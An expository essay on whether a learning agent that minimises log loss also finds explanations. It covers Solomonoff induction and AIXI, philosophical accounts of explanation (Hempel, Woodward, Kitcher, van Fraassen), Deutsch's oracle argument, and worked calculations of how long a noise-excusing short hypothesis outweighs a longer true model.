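# Prediction and explanation as goals of a learning agent

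## What does it mean to aim at prediction, and what to aim at explanation?

A learner can try to predict or explain the data it receives. To predict is to state, before an observation arrives, how probable each possible outcome is. To explain is to state what produces the observations and why they are as they are. Astronomers can predict the position of Mars for any night next year, and they can explain its motion by the pull of the sun's gravity. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about how closely prediction and explanation are related. Statisticians face the same question when they choose a model, as do computer scientists when they train a system to predict the next item in a sequence and then ask what else it has learned.

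### The forecasting game

The simplest version of the problem has one agent and one stream of inputs. Inputs, or sense data, are whatever the agent observes, in the form of a sequence of symbols, such as the digits of Mars's position each night or a string of zeros and ones. At every step the agent uses the sequence so far to give a probability to each possible next symbol. It then observes the next symbol and receives a penalty, and the next round begins. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) takes this game with binary symbols as the basic problem of inductive learning. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) shows how to turn even a classification task into this kind of problem. The sequence lists each item followed by its class and ends with an item that has no class yet, which the agent has to predict as the next symbol.

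A standard penalty is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened, measured in bits. If the agent gave the symbol that arrives a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.15 bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1. It is zero for a probability of 1 and infinite for a probability of 0, so an agent should be careful about giving any symbol a probability of zero.

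An agent's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it in effect gave to the whole sequence, so a lower total means a higher probability. Suppose the agent gave 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the three symbols that arrived. Its losses sum to about 4.5 bits. The product of the three probabilities is 0.045, and minus the base-2 logarithm of 0.045 is also about 4.5. Log loss also penalizes exaggeration. If a 1 has a 0.7 chance of coming next, an agent that forecasts 0.7 loses 0.88 bits on average in that round, and an agent that forecasts 0.9 loses 1.10.

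An agent aims purely at prediction when this total is the only thing it tries to keep down. Nobody asks it for reasons.

### Hypotheses and evidence

In this setting, a hypothesis is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next input, given the inputs so far. This is less demanding than the everyday notion. Rathmanner and Hutter, who treat hypotheses, models and environments as the same thing, point out that a hypothesis need not contain any meaningful mechanism, because a probability distribution over observations is enough. For example, the fair-coin hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.5 whatever came before. A hypothesis about a deck of cards in a known order gives probability 1 to a single card at each step, determined by the cards already dealt.

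An agent with several hypotheses starts by giving each a prior, a probability that it holds before any data arrive. Bayes' theorem then fixes how the data should move these probabilities. For two rival hypotheses the rule is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability that A gave to the input ÷ probability that B gave to it)

Suppose A gives a 1 probability 0.9 at every step, B gives it 0.5, and the agent starts by favouring B by 4 to 1. If the first observation is a 1, the odds for A are multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities, 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. They rise from 0.25 to 0.45, and A's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.31. Two more 1s raise A's probability to 0.59. A single 0 then multiplies the odds by 0.2 and lowers A's probability to 0.23.

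The same calculation works in bits. Each 1 added 0.15 bits to A's log loss and 1 bit to B's, and the difference of 0.85 bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1.8. The agent can also forecast without choosing between A and B, by averaging their forecasts weighted by their current probabilities. After the three 1s, this average gives another 1 a probability of 0.74. A hypothesis that forecasts badly counts for less in later averages.

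### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

This leaves open which hypotheses go on the list and how much weight each should start with. In the early 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed including every computable hypothesis and making its starting weight depend on its length.

The notion of length that he needed is now named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer, an idealised machine that can run any program. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists of a thousand 9s, which a one-line loop can print. The other is random, and a program can do no better than contain all its digits and print them. Switching to another universal machine changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator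 between the two machines. But Sterkenburg notes that for one particular string, someone free to choose the machines can make the difference as large as they like.

Now give every program of n bits the weight 2^(-n). This is the probability of hitting on the program by accident, by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned prior probabilities to sequences in this spirit, from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce them. In modern notation the probability of a sequence x is

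M(x) = the sum of 2^(-length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

where the sum leaves out programs with idle bits at the end. The forecast for a next symbol a is M(xa) ÷ M(x), the weight of the programs that print x and then a, as a share of the weight of all those that print x. Solomonoff induction is prediction by this formula. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that it comes, up to a constant factor, to Bayesian updating over a class that includes every computable hypothesis, chancy ones too, with a prior of 2^(-K) for a hypothesis of Kolmogorov complexity K. So a hypothesis ten bits more complex than its rival starts 1,024 to 1 behind, and it draws level once its forecasts have saved ten bits of log loss.

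No actual machine can learn to predict every computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a short argument for this that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A computer can only approximate Solomonoff's forecasts, through a series of approximations that converge in the limit but may get worse along the way.

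Solomonoff induction only predicts, and its forecasts don't affect the next symbol. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, also acts. At each step it chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. It gives simpler environments more weight, as Solomonoff induction does, and takes the course of action with the highest expected total future reward. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with those weights, though AIXI does not do best in every environment. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is incomputable, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm.

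Unlike these two agents, the agent in Sunehag and Hutter's *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) must name a program, which a loss function compares with the program that generates the data. If the loss depends only on the bits that the chosen program prints, the task is prediction, and the program is just a way to represent a forecast. If the loss depends on which program the agent chose, Sunehag and Hutter view the task as identifying an explanatory hypothesis. Two programs that print the same bits forever are equally good as forecasts, but one can still be the wrong answer when the task is to identify the program.

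### Three accounts of explanation

Whether naming the right program amounts to an explanation depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers have not settled that. But most accounts assume that a set of claims can be true, accurate and well supported and still explain nothing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. For example, a birdwatcher's guide may describe a species' plumage perfectly without explaining why the bird looks like that.

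Carl Hempel, who set out his "deductive-nomological" model with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, held that explaining something means deriving it from laws. On this model, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. The premises must be true, the conclusion must follow from them logically, and at least one premise must be a law of nature without which the argument would fail. For example, Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity together entail where Mars will be on a later date. A generalisation that is true only by accident can't take the place of a law. In Hempel's example, the fact that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald does not explain why any one of them is bald. The law that gases at constant pressure expand as they heat up, however, does explain why a particular balloon swelled.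 Hempel never found a satisfactory way to distinguish laws from accidental generalisations. He thought an explanation should show that the event "was to be expected", and where only statistical laws were available, he required that they make the outcome highly probable.

James Woodward's 2003 account instead bases explanation on what would change under intervention. An intervention is an outside change to one factor that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that factor. Explaining the orbit of Mars then means knowing how it would differ if the sun were heavier, or if something knocked the planet onto a faster course. Nobody can carry out these experiments, but the account requires only that the questions have answers and that the explanation supplies them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel's theory links explanation to information that helps with prediction,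 while Woodward's links it to information that helps with manipulation and control.

Philip Kitcher argued in 1989 that a science explains by unification, which means deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument. A pattern is a template with blanks and rules for filling them in. The rules have to be strict, since a template loose enough to fit anything would unify everything trivially. Newton's mechanics is the standard example, because the same pattern yields both the path of Mars and the fall of a stone. Unification reduces, in Kitcher's words, "the number of facts we have to accept as ultimate". Unlike Woodward, who starts with causes, Kitcher holds that our judgments about what causes what grow out of our efforts to unify. Whether a derivation explains therefore depends on how much else the same pattern covers, so nobody can tell by inspecting the derivation alone.

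### Fit, accuracy and truth

People who say that a hypothesis "works" may mean that it fits past data, that it is accurate on new data, or that it is true of the generating process (whatever produces the inputs). A hypothesis may meet some of these standards but not others.

A hypothesis can fit all the past data and still be useless for prediction. Suppose a hypothesis lists every recorded position of Mars and adds that tomorrow the planet may be anywhere. It gives probability 1 to all the data so far but doesn't help predict any later position. The agent in the forecasting game can't benefit from such a hypothesis, because it must commit to a prediction before each symbol arrives. Its log loss therefore measures accuracy on data that were new at the time. A researcher who picks a model after looking at all the data has no such safeguard against choosing one that only fits the past.

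It is harder to score a hypothesis on its truth than on its predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss a coin toss, which they take to follow from ordinary physics. Someone with exact knowledge of the throw and the air could calculate the result, so the chance of heads is actually close to 0 or 1 once the coin leaves the finger. A hypothesis that gives each side a probability of 0.5 is therefore wrong about the process, but it is still very hard to beat for an agent that sees only a list of past results. A learner can also have the right equation and predict badly because it has too few data to estimate the numbers in it. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that only the predictions matter from a purely utilitarian point of view, and that an agent need not identify the true distribution to predict well.

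In statistics, Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as applying a statistical model or data-mining algorithm to data to predict new or future observations. She sets aside descriptive modelling, which only summarises data compactly.

Shmueli's example of explanatory work is a 2003 study of online shopping by Gefen, Karahanna and Straub. It starts from a theory about constructs, which are abstractions such as trust and perceived ease of use, and then turns to measurements that stand in for them. A researcher with this aim wants the statistical model to match the theory's causal function as closely as possible, and uses the data to test the theory. A researcher who wants to predict cares about the measurements themselves and will use whatever function forecasts them well. This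 may be a false function, since Shmueli's decomposition of prediction error shows that a false function can predict with less error than the true one.

The causal part of explanatory modelling often comes from the theory alone. Shmueli conjectures that social scientists almost always test their causal hypotheses by applying association models, such as regressions, to observational data. Many of them assume that a model with high explanatory power must predict well, and few check. She and Koppius searched 1,072 papers published in two leading information-systems journals between 1990 and 2006. They found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, seven of which did proper predictive modelling or testing.

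Those researchers move from explanation to prediction without examining the step. A learning agent scored only by log loss raises the opposite question of whether aiming at prediction also leads to explanation. Suppose the agent gets its total loss as low as any agent could. It may have found laws in Hempel's sense, answers to Woodward's questions about interventions, or a few patterns that cover many facts, as Kitcher wanted. Or it may have only good forecasts.

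## Can something be predicted perfectly and still lack an explanation?

In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch argues that even perfect forecasts could not replace explanations. He imagines an alien giving humanity an "oracle" that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but provides no explanations. Unlike the agent in the forecasting game, the oracle can also predict the outcomes of experiments that nobody will ever perform.

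### The oracle

The oracle takes the description of an experiment and returns the outcome, so its owners must already know which experiments to ask about. Suppose they want to build an interstellar spaceship. If they describe a design and a test flight, the oracle predicts how the flight will go, but it can't supply the design. If it predicts that the ship will explode on take-off, the owners still don't know how to prevent the explosion. They have to work out what might cause it, and Deutsch argues that this requires understanding how the ship was supposed to work.

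Physicists would also have to think of a theory, and an experiment to test it, before they could ask the oracle anything. The oracle would therefore replace laboratories and particle accelerators, but physicists would still need theories. They would also still do some experiments themselves, because many would take too long to describe to the oracle accurately enough. Deutsch concludes that the physical world is already such an oracle, since anyone who performs an experiment gets the right result without an explanation.

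He allows that in a few applications, such as weather forecasting, people might be almost as happy with a forecast without an explanation, provided it was complete and perfect. Real forecasts are neither, so it helps to know whether tomorrow's wind will come from a nearby area of high pressure or from a distant hurricane, since a hurricane calls for more precautions. Deutsch (1998), in *A new fabric of reality?*, makes a similar point about medicine. Doctors may recognise a disease, predict its course and, with great luck, cure it with a drug that works for unknown reasons, but he thinks wiping out the disease takes an explanation.

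Deutsch overstates one step when he writes that the owners would need to understand the ship before they could improve the design in any way. They could change the design at random, ask the oracle about each variant and keep whichever it predicts will fly furthest. Natural selection improved birds' wings in roughly this way, without anyone understanding them. But there are so many possible designs, and almost all changes to a spaceship make it worse, so someone who starts from a heap of metal could keep asking forever. A theory of how rockets work narrows the search to a few designs worth asking about. Deutsch's argument therefore shows that an oracle without explanations is very hard to use, but not that it is useless.

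The owners might ask the oracle to predict the final report of fifty good physicists shut in a building for thirty years, which counts as one of the "any possible experiment" cases. The predicted report might contain the explanation that the owners want. Deutsch's remark about typing is a practical objection to this, since nobody could describe fifty physicists in enough detail. Even if somebody could, the explanation would come from the physicists whose work the oracle predicts, and the owners would still have to understand it.

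### The case for settling for predictions

Deutsch argues against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is an instrument for making predictions and has no other content. As an example, he cites a comment by the physicist Steven Weinberg in the textbook *Gravitation and Cosmology*. Weinberg wrote that the important thing is to predict the images on astronomers' photographic plates, the frequencies of spectral lines and so on, and that it "simply doesn't matter" whether one ascribes the predictions to gravitational fields or to curved space and time.

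There are good reasons to trust today's predictions while staying neutral about today's explanations. An experiment can only check what a theory implies about observations. If two theories are empirically equivalent, meaning that they give the same probabilities to every possible sequence of observations, no experiment will ever favour one of them. The history of physics also gives some reason for caution about explanations. Einstein replaced Newton's explanation of gravity as a force with the curvature of space and time, yet Newton's formulas still predict most planetary motions very well.

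Deutsch agrees that scientists use a crucial experiment to choose between rival theories by comparing their predictions with the result. But most theories are never tested. One of his examples is the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test this, but nobody will, because the theory doesn't explain how the cure would work. Infinitely many theories like it are compatible with the evidence so far. Deutsch, who also denies that theories should have probabilities, thinks scientists are right to reject them for being bad explanations. An instrumentalist could reply that similar remedies have a poor record, so we can predict from past cases that this one will probably fail, without taking a view on what science is for.

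Deutsch's other argument is historical. The Inquisition, which convicted Galileo of heresy in 1633, did not object to using Copernicus's theory to make accurate predictions, but it did object to the claim that the earth really moves. Deutsch thinks that many influential twentieth-century philosophers and scientists in effect took the Inquisition's side. By their standard, he says, one could also hold that dinosaurs never lived and that their fossils came into being with the rest of the earth in 4004 BC, since this is consistent with all known observations. An instrumentalist can't easily call this theory false, but can call it clumsy, because to use it one has to work out which fossils evolution would have left and then add that none of it happened.

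The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a more careful position, constructive empiricism, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On his view, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, which means that everything they imply about observable things and events is true, including past and future events and those nobody witnesses. A living dinosaur would have been visible to anyone standing near it, so a constructive empiricist can say that the story about 4004 BC is false. Constructive empiricists are neutral only about things that no human could perceive unaided, such as electrons. Van Fraassen accepts that statements about electrons are true or false, but denies that a scientist who accepts the theory has to believe them.

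Van Fraassen treats explanation as a practical virtue of theories. An explanation answers a why-question, and what counts as a good answer depends on what the person asking wants to know. An engineer who asks why a spacecraft exploded may mean why it exploded when the last one flew safely, or why it exploded on take-off rather than in orbit, and these questions call for different answers. A theory that helps answer them is worth having, but van Fraassen thinks this is no reason to believe its claims about unobservable things.

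The oracle argument therefore works better against some opponents than others. Deutsch describes instrumentalists as people who regard explanations as psychological props that make theories more memorable and entertaining. The spaceship example is a good answer to them, because the builders could make no progress without an idea of how the ship works. But van Fraassen can accept the whole example, because the builders' need for an explanation doesn't show whether the unobservable things it mentions exist.

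### Hempel's symmetry thesis

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argued that explanations and predictions have the same logical form, since both derive an event from laws and facts. The argument is an explanation if someone gives it after the event has happened and a prediction if they give it before. They called this difference pragmatic and held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction.

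Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, recalls that gunners knew from experience that a cannon shoots furthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. They could predict the best elevation without knowing why it was best. Galileo explained it by deriving it from his laws of motion. The same laws let him predict that shots fired equally far above and below 45 degrees have equal ranges, which he thought perhaps nobody had observed.

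By 1965 Hempel had split the thesis into two claims. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction, but left open the second, that every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation.

The best-known counterexample to the claim that predictions explain is the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. If a pole 10 metres high stands on level ground with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, its shadow must be 17.3 metres long, because light travels in straight lines. This derivation from a law and particular facts explains the shadow's length. But the same law, together with the sun's position and the shadow's length, also implies that the pole is 10 metres high. Someone who can see only the shadow can therefore predict the pole's height correctly, yet hardly anyone would say that the pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 17.3 metres long. Salmon,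 in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, attributes this difference to causation, since the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

Van Fraassen answered with a story about a tower whose builder chose its height so that the shadow would reach a particular terrace. He argued that the length of this shadow does explain the tower's height, so the direction of explanation depends on the context. But the story doesn't show that an ordinary flagpole's shadow explains its height. The builder's wish for a shadow of that length explains the tower's height, and he had that wish before the tower or its shadow existed.

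Salmon lists more similar cases. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading is a sign of a storm but doesn't explain it, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. Long before Newton, sailors could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon, but they had no idea why the two were related. In another example, a man takes his wife's birth-control pills for a year and doesn't become pregnant. No man who takes the pill becomes pregnant, so the prediction is perfect, but the pills aren't the reason he doesn't become pregnant.

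Hempel considered the case of Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. Doctors can use them to predict the fever that follows, but the spots don't explain the fever. Hempel suggested that this may be because no real law connects the two, since a small local dose of the virus might produce the spots without the full disease. This reply may work for measles, but it won't work for the flagpole, because the law that light travels in straight lines is a real law and nothing else in the derivation of the pole's height is doubtful.

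### Syphilis and paresis

Hempel defended the claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction. Michael Scriven attacked it with the example of paresis, a late form of syphilis. Only people whose syphilis has gone untreated through its earlier stages can develop paresis, and a doctor explains a patient's paresis by the untreated syphilis. But according to Salmon, only about 25% of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the better prediction for any one of them is that they won't. If the doctor's account is an explanation, it is one that could not have served as a prediction.

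Hempel argued that something necessary for an event need not explain it. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but nobody would explain a man's winning the first prize by saying that he had bought a ticket.

Hempel gave a fuller answer for a similar case, skin cancer after strong ultraviolet radiation. Most people exposed to the radiation don't get cancer. Suppose that some people are sensitive to it and always get cancer when exposed. Exposure and sensitivity together explain the cancer, and anyone who knew of both could have predicted it. But doctors may have no test for sensitivity except to wait and see who falls ill. They then learn one of the facts in the explanation from the event they want to explain. Hempel called such explanations "self-evidencing" and thought them legitimate. In his view, they show only that people sometimes learn the relevant facts too late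 to make the prediction, and someone may yet find a test that detects sensitivity in advance.

This saves the thesis if there is a hidden factor, as there may well be for paresis. If there were none, and chance alone determined which patients developed the disease, Hempel would have to say that nothing explains why a particular patient did. Salmon thinks Scriven's case counts against the thesis once the thesis covers statistical explanations. No such case can count against it for deductive explanations, because in those the event follows logically from the premises.

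Predictions in Scriven's argument are yes or no, but in the forecasting game they are probabilities, so knowing who has syphilis helps a great deal. Suppose that one person in ten in some population has latent untreated syphilis. A forecaster who doesn't know who they are gives everyone a 2.5% chance of paresis and loses 5.3 bits whenever a case occurs. A forecaster who knows gives 25% to the infected and loses 2 bits. The explanation improves the forecasts even though it never makes paresis likely. In the flagpole case, an explanation can't improve the forecast, because the prediction of the flagpole's height is already perfect.

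### The Babylonian astronomers

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield found the same separation of prediction and explanation in the history of astronomy. According to Science 2.0's *Why Greeks Were Theorists*, they argued in *The Fabric of the Heavens* that the Babylonians made excellent predictions from careful records and skilful mathematics but couldn't explain why they worked. The Greeks were obsessed with theory but made rather bad predictions for a long time.

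More recent scholarship supports part of this. Rochberg (2018) finds it difficult to argue that Babylonian astronomers produced models in the modern sense, because their predictive schemes have no clear "ontological reference". A scheme can give good forecasts even if it is unclear what its steps stand for in the heavens, if anything. This evidence comes from the surviving mathematical texts, and an astronomer may have had ideas about the heavens that he didn't need for his calculations. The forecasts weren't perfect, but the case shows that people can become very good at prediction with methods that don't contain an explanation, and that an interest in explanation doesn't quickly lead to good forecasts.

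### Asking for the right predictions

Deutsch has also used a conjuring trick to separate prediction from explanation. A spectator who has seen the trick before can predict that the cups will be empty and still have no idea where the balls went. One reply is that this spectator has only had to answer easy questions. Harder ones include what the audience would see if the cups were transparent or, when the conjuror saws someone in half, what would be visible with three sides of the box removed. Nobody can reliably answer such questions without knowing how the trick works. On this view, a gap in someone's explanation will always lead to a wrong prediction if they are asked for enough predictions.

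The reply works well when the forecaster can predict only a narrow range of cases. Someone who thinks that the shadow determines the flagpole's height will wrongly predict that the height changes when an intervention, such as adding a second lamp, changes the shadow. The sailors who knew the tides could not have predicted the tides on a planet with two moons.

Someone still has to think of the right questions. Asking about transparent cups is a good idea because the person asking already suspects that something happens inside the cups. This is not a fault in the oracle's predictions, which are all correct by definition. If its owners ask what the audience would see with transparent cups, the oracle might predict a ball dropping into the conjuror's hand. They would then know how the trick works, so the answer to one well-chosen question is practically the explanation. Gravity is harder because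 nobody could watch space and time curve. The owners could collect any number of predictions about planets and light and would still have to come up with the idea of curvature themselves.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has compared Deutsch's view of science with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality who defends Solomonoff induction as an idealised model of how to reason. On several points Ngo prefers Yudkowsky's view. Deutsch says that good explanations are hard to vary because every part plays a role. He denies that this is the same as being simple, since "the gods did it" is simple but a bad explanation. Ngo answers that a version of this theory that actually predicted the data would have to encode all of it, which would make the theory very complex. He adds that Newton's law of gravity was a great theory although it wasn't meant to explain why gravity works that way,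 so a theory that mainly predicts can be a step towards one that explains more.

But Ngo thinks the oracle is a strong argument against Solomonoff induction. The program with the most weight might be a simulation of the whole world, and a person who examined it might find it almost as hard to understand as the world. In a sense it would contain the laws of physics, but Ngo suspects that extracting them could be harder than discovering them by studying the world directly.

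Deutsch stipulates that the oracle provides no explanations, and his argument about the spaceship concerns people who receive only its answers. This leaves open whether the device has an explanatory model inside. The visitors who built it presumably understood a good deal of physics. Similarly, an agent with very low log loss might predict well because it has found the laws behind its inputs, even though a list of its forecasts would never reveal them.

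The oracle argument shows that correct answers to all possible queries are not yet an explanation that anyone can use. It doesn't settle whether an explanation contains anything more than those answers in a convenient form. The oracle can answer Woodward's questions about interventions, as long as each intervention counts as a possible experiment. But its owners lack a short statement from which they could work out the answers themselves. Deutsch thinks they also lack a true account of a reality that nobody observes directly. Weinberg provides a test case, in which descriptions using gravitational fields and curved space and time lead to the same predictions. If one description is right and the other is wrong, no query to the oracle could reveal which.

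## Does an agent scored on its next input discard explanations that fail on sense data?

In an online discussion of AIXI, one participant argued that the agent predicts its inputs and doesn't try to explain them. In this view, AIXI will discard a program that "explains away" sense data because the program can't predict what comes next. Another participant replied that real sensors make errors, so an agent has to consider hypotheses in which some of its data are wrong. Solomonoff's prior strongly favours short programs, so a short, false hypothesis that includes a noisy sensor might beat a true one that is a million bits longer. The agent would then, like a crackpot scientist, keep the simplest theory and attribute every contrary measurement to error.

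Both were partly right. A hypothesis loses weight when it fails on the data, but it can fail a great many times before a much longer rival overtakes it.

### How a hypothesis loses weight

Under Bayes' theorem, an agent in effect multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the new input. A deterministic program gives one symbol a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. If the symbol with probability 0 arrives, the program's weight falls to zero, and no later success can restore it. If a hypothesis instead gives each of its forecasts a probability of 0.9, a success multiplies its weight by 0.9 and a miss by 0.1, so the weight may become tiny but never reaches zero.

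The crackpot scientist can decide after each measurement whether the instrument was faulty, but in the forecasting game a hypothesis must assign a probability to a fault before the reading arrives. If this probability is 1 in 1,000, each fault adds about 10 bits to the hypothesis's loss. A higher probability reduces the loss from faults but increases the loss from every good reading. An excuse that covers any reading amounts to assigning each symbol a probability of 0.5, which adds one bit of loss per input.

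A hypothesis can also estimate its error rate from the record so far. One classic estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, is (misses + 1) / (inputs + 2). On 100 inputs with 10 misses, a hypothesis with a fixed error rate of 10% loses 46.9 bits, and one that uses Laplace's rule loses 50.6. Over two million inputs with the same share of misses, learning the rate adds only about 11 bits to the total loss.

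### Deterministic programs with exceptions

A deterministic program can account for noisy data by combining a simple rule with a list of the inputs at which to reverse the rule. Some participants objected that AIXI could never represent a noisy sensor or even a fair coin, because it considers only deterministic programs. Every program in Solomonoff's formula for M(x) does print a definite sequence, and one wrong bit removes it from the sum. But a program with such a list stays in the sum as long as the list is right.

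The list makes the program longer. There are about 17 trillion ways to place 10 exceptions among 100 inputs, so picking out one of them takes 43.98 bits. Stating that the number of exceptions is 10, when it could be anything from 0 to 100, takes another 6.66 bits. The total of 50.6 bits is exactly what the hypothesis with Laplace's rule lost on the same inputs. A list of exceptions therefore reduces a deterministic program's weight by the same factor as the misses reduce a probabilistic hypothesis's weight.

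A list of past exceptions doesn't predict future ones, but the agent can still give them a probability because it weighs many programs. Suppose a program consists of a rule followed by a long string of bits. Before each output, it reads two bits from the string and reverses the rule's forecast if both are 1. Any such program that has printed the data so far has four continuations of equal length, one for each possible pair of bits. Three print the rule's forecast next and one prints the opposite. Each continuation is deterministic, but together they give the rule's forecast a probability of 0.75. For a fair coin, the program copies its remaining bits to the output, so each of the two possible next bits gets a probability of 0.5.

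The same reasoning works for any computable probabilities. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines Solomonoff's prior by feeding fair coin flips to a universal machine. The early flips can encode a rule, and the later ones can supply the random numbers it needs. Adding up deterministic programs is therefore another way of averaging over probabilistic hypotheses.

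*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) defines both constructions formally. In the second, the agent averages over all enumerable semimeasures, which are hypotheses whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. They may leave some probability unassigned because a program can stop printing. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) states that every program-based prior equals such an average, and vice versa. So the agent can represent a noisy sensor, and whether it should believe its sensor is noisy depends on the probabilities.

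### A million-bit handicap

Suppose the true model predicts every input with certainty, but its program is 1,000,000 bits longer than a rival's. The rival uses a simple rule and treats every departure from it as sensor noise. It gives each forecast a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Before any input arrives, the odds favor the rival by 2^1,000,000 to 1.

The rival loses 0.152 bits on a success and 3.322 bits on a miss, so its average loss is

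(0.9 × 0.152) + (0.1 × 3.322) = 0.469 bits per input

The true model loses nothing, so its weight matches the rival's only after about 2.13 million inputs (1,000,000 ÷ 0.469). By then the rival has mispredicted about 213,000 of them.

After that, the odds in favour of the true model double about every two inputs. If two of every twenty inputs are misses, then twenty inputs before the crossover the agent favours the rival by about 670 to 1, and twenty inputs after it the agent favours the true model by the same odds. Its forecasts change just as suddenly. When the two models disagree, the agent gives the right symbol a probability of about 0.1 until shortly before the crossover, 0.55 at the crossover, and close to 1 soon afterwards.

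The wait depends on how often the rival fails. The table assumes that the rival has the right error rate and that the true model is still a million bits longer.

| Inputs the rival mispredicts | Its loss per input | Inputs until the true model draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 million |
| 1 in 4 | 0.811 bits | 1.23 million |
| 1 in 10 | 0.469 bits | 2.13 million |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits | 12.4 million |
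| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0114 bits | 87.7 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000214 bits | 46.8 billion |

False hypotheses that rarely fail last longest. An agent that receives one bit per second would need 25 days to overcome the million-bit handicap if the false hypothesis failed on one input in ten, almost three years if it failed on one in a thousand, and nearly 1,500 years if it failed on one in a million. But a camera that delivers a million black or white pixels per frame would supply the 2.13 million inputs needed in the one-in-ten case within three frames.

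The true model catches up sooner if the rival is overconfident. A rival that assigns its forecasts a probability of 0.99 but is right only 90% of the time loses 0.677 bits per input, so the true model needs 1.48 million inputs to catch up.

Comparing only two hypotheses may also exaggerate the wait, because the agent's list includes the hypotheses in between. Suppose that adding 100 bits to the simple rule reduces its misses from 10% to 9%. This saves 0.033 bits per input, so the improved rule overtakes the original after about 3,100 inputs. The agent can then move towards the truth in small steps, unless the parts of the true model are useless on their own. For example, if the apparent noise is really a message in a good cipher, half the key may not improve the forecasts at all.

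### When "noise" is the right answer

Suppose that a fault makes a sensor invert every tenth reading. A hypothesis that adds this fault to the simple rule might be 30 bits longer than one that treats the inversions as random. The longer hypothesis saves 0.469 bits per input, so it makes up the extra length after 64 inputs. After another hundred, the odds in its favour are more than 100 trillion to 1. The agent has discarded the noise hypothesis because the inversions followed a pattern and there were enough inputs for the savings to outweigh the extra length.

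With the million-bit model, the errors also have a pattern, but for the first 2.13 million inputs the data don't outweigh the model's length, so the agent treats the errors as noise. It calculates correctly from its prior, but it is wrong about the process generating its inputs. During this period, AIXI would choose its actions as if a tenth of its inputs were noise.

The errors may also have no pattern, for example if heat in the electronics flips readings at random. "Noise" is then the right description of them. A program that predicts these flips has to contain them, which makes it longer by about as many bits as its correct predictions save, so it can't be expected to do better than the noise hypothesis. The agent keeps losing 0.469 bits per input, and no other agent that sees the same inputs can do better on average.

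This also answers the objection that Solomonoff induction must overfit because every surviving program reproduces the past data exactly, including noise that doesn't help predict future data. The programs differ in the noise they predict next, so averaging their predictions keeps only what they share, which is the rule behind the data and the frequency of the noise.

An agent can't always tell whether its errors have no pattern or follow one it hasn't found yet, because no general procedure can prove that a long string has no shorter description. It also can't use log loss to tell whether random errors come from the sensor or from what the sensor measures, if both hypotheses give every input the same probability.

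### How much the agent can lose

However long the agent stays with a false hypothesis, there is a limit to the total damage. Suppose that some hypothesis on the agent's list has starting weight w and gives the whole sequence x a probability of P(x). The agent's own probability for x is a sum over all hypotheses, and one term in this sum is w × P(x). The other terms can't be negative, so

agent's probability for x ≥ w × P(x)

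Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns probabilities into total log losses and reverses the inequality:

agent's loss ≤ the hypothesis's loss − log2(w)

The excess, which Sterkenburg calls regret, is therefore at most −log2(w). For a hypothesis with a starting weight of 2^(-20), the bound is 20 bits, however long the sequence is. The proof requires no assumption about where the data come from, so the agent predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis on the list even if all of them are false.

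If the simple rule takes 1,000 bits and the true model takes 1,001,000, the agent's total loss can exceed the true model's by at most about 1,001,000 bits. The agent loses at least one bit each time it assigns a probability of 0.5 or less to the symbol that arrives, while the true model loses nothing. So the agent can't make such a prediction much more than a million times, however long it runs.

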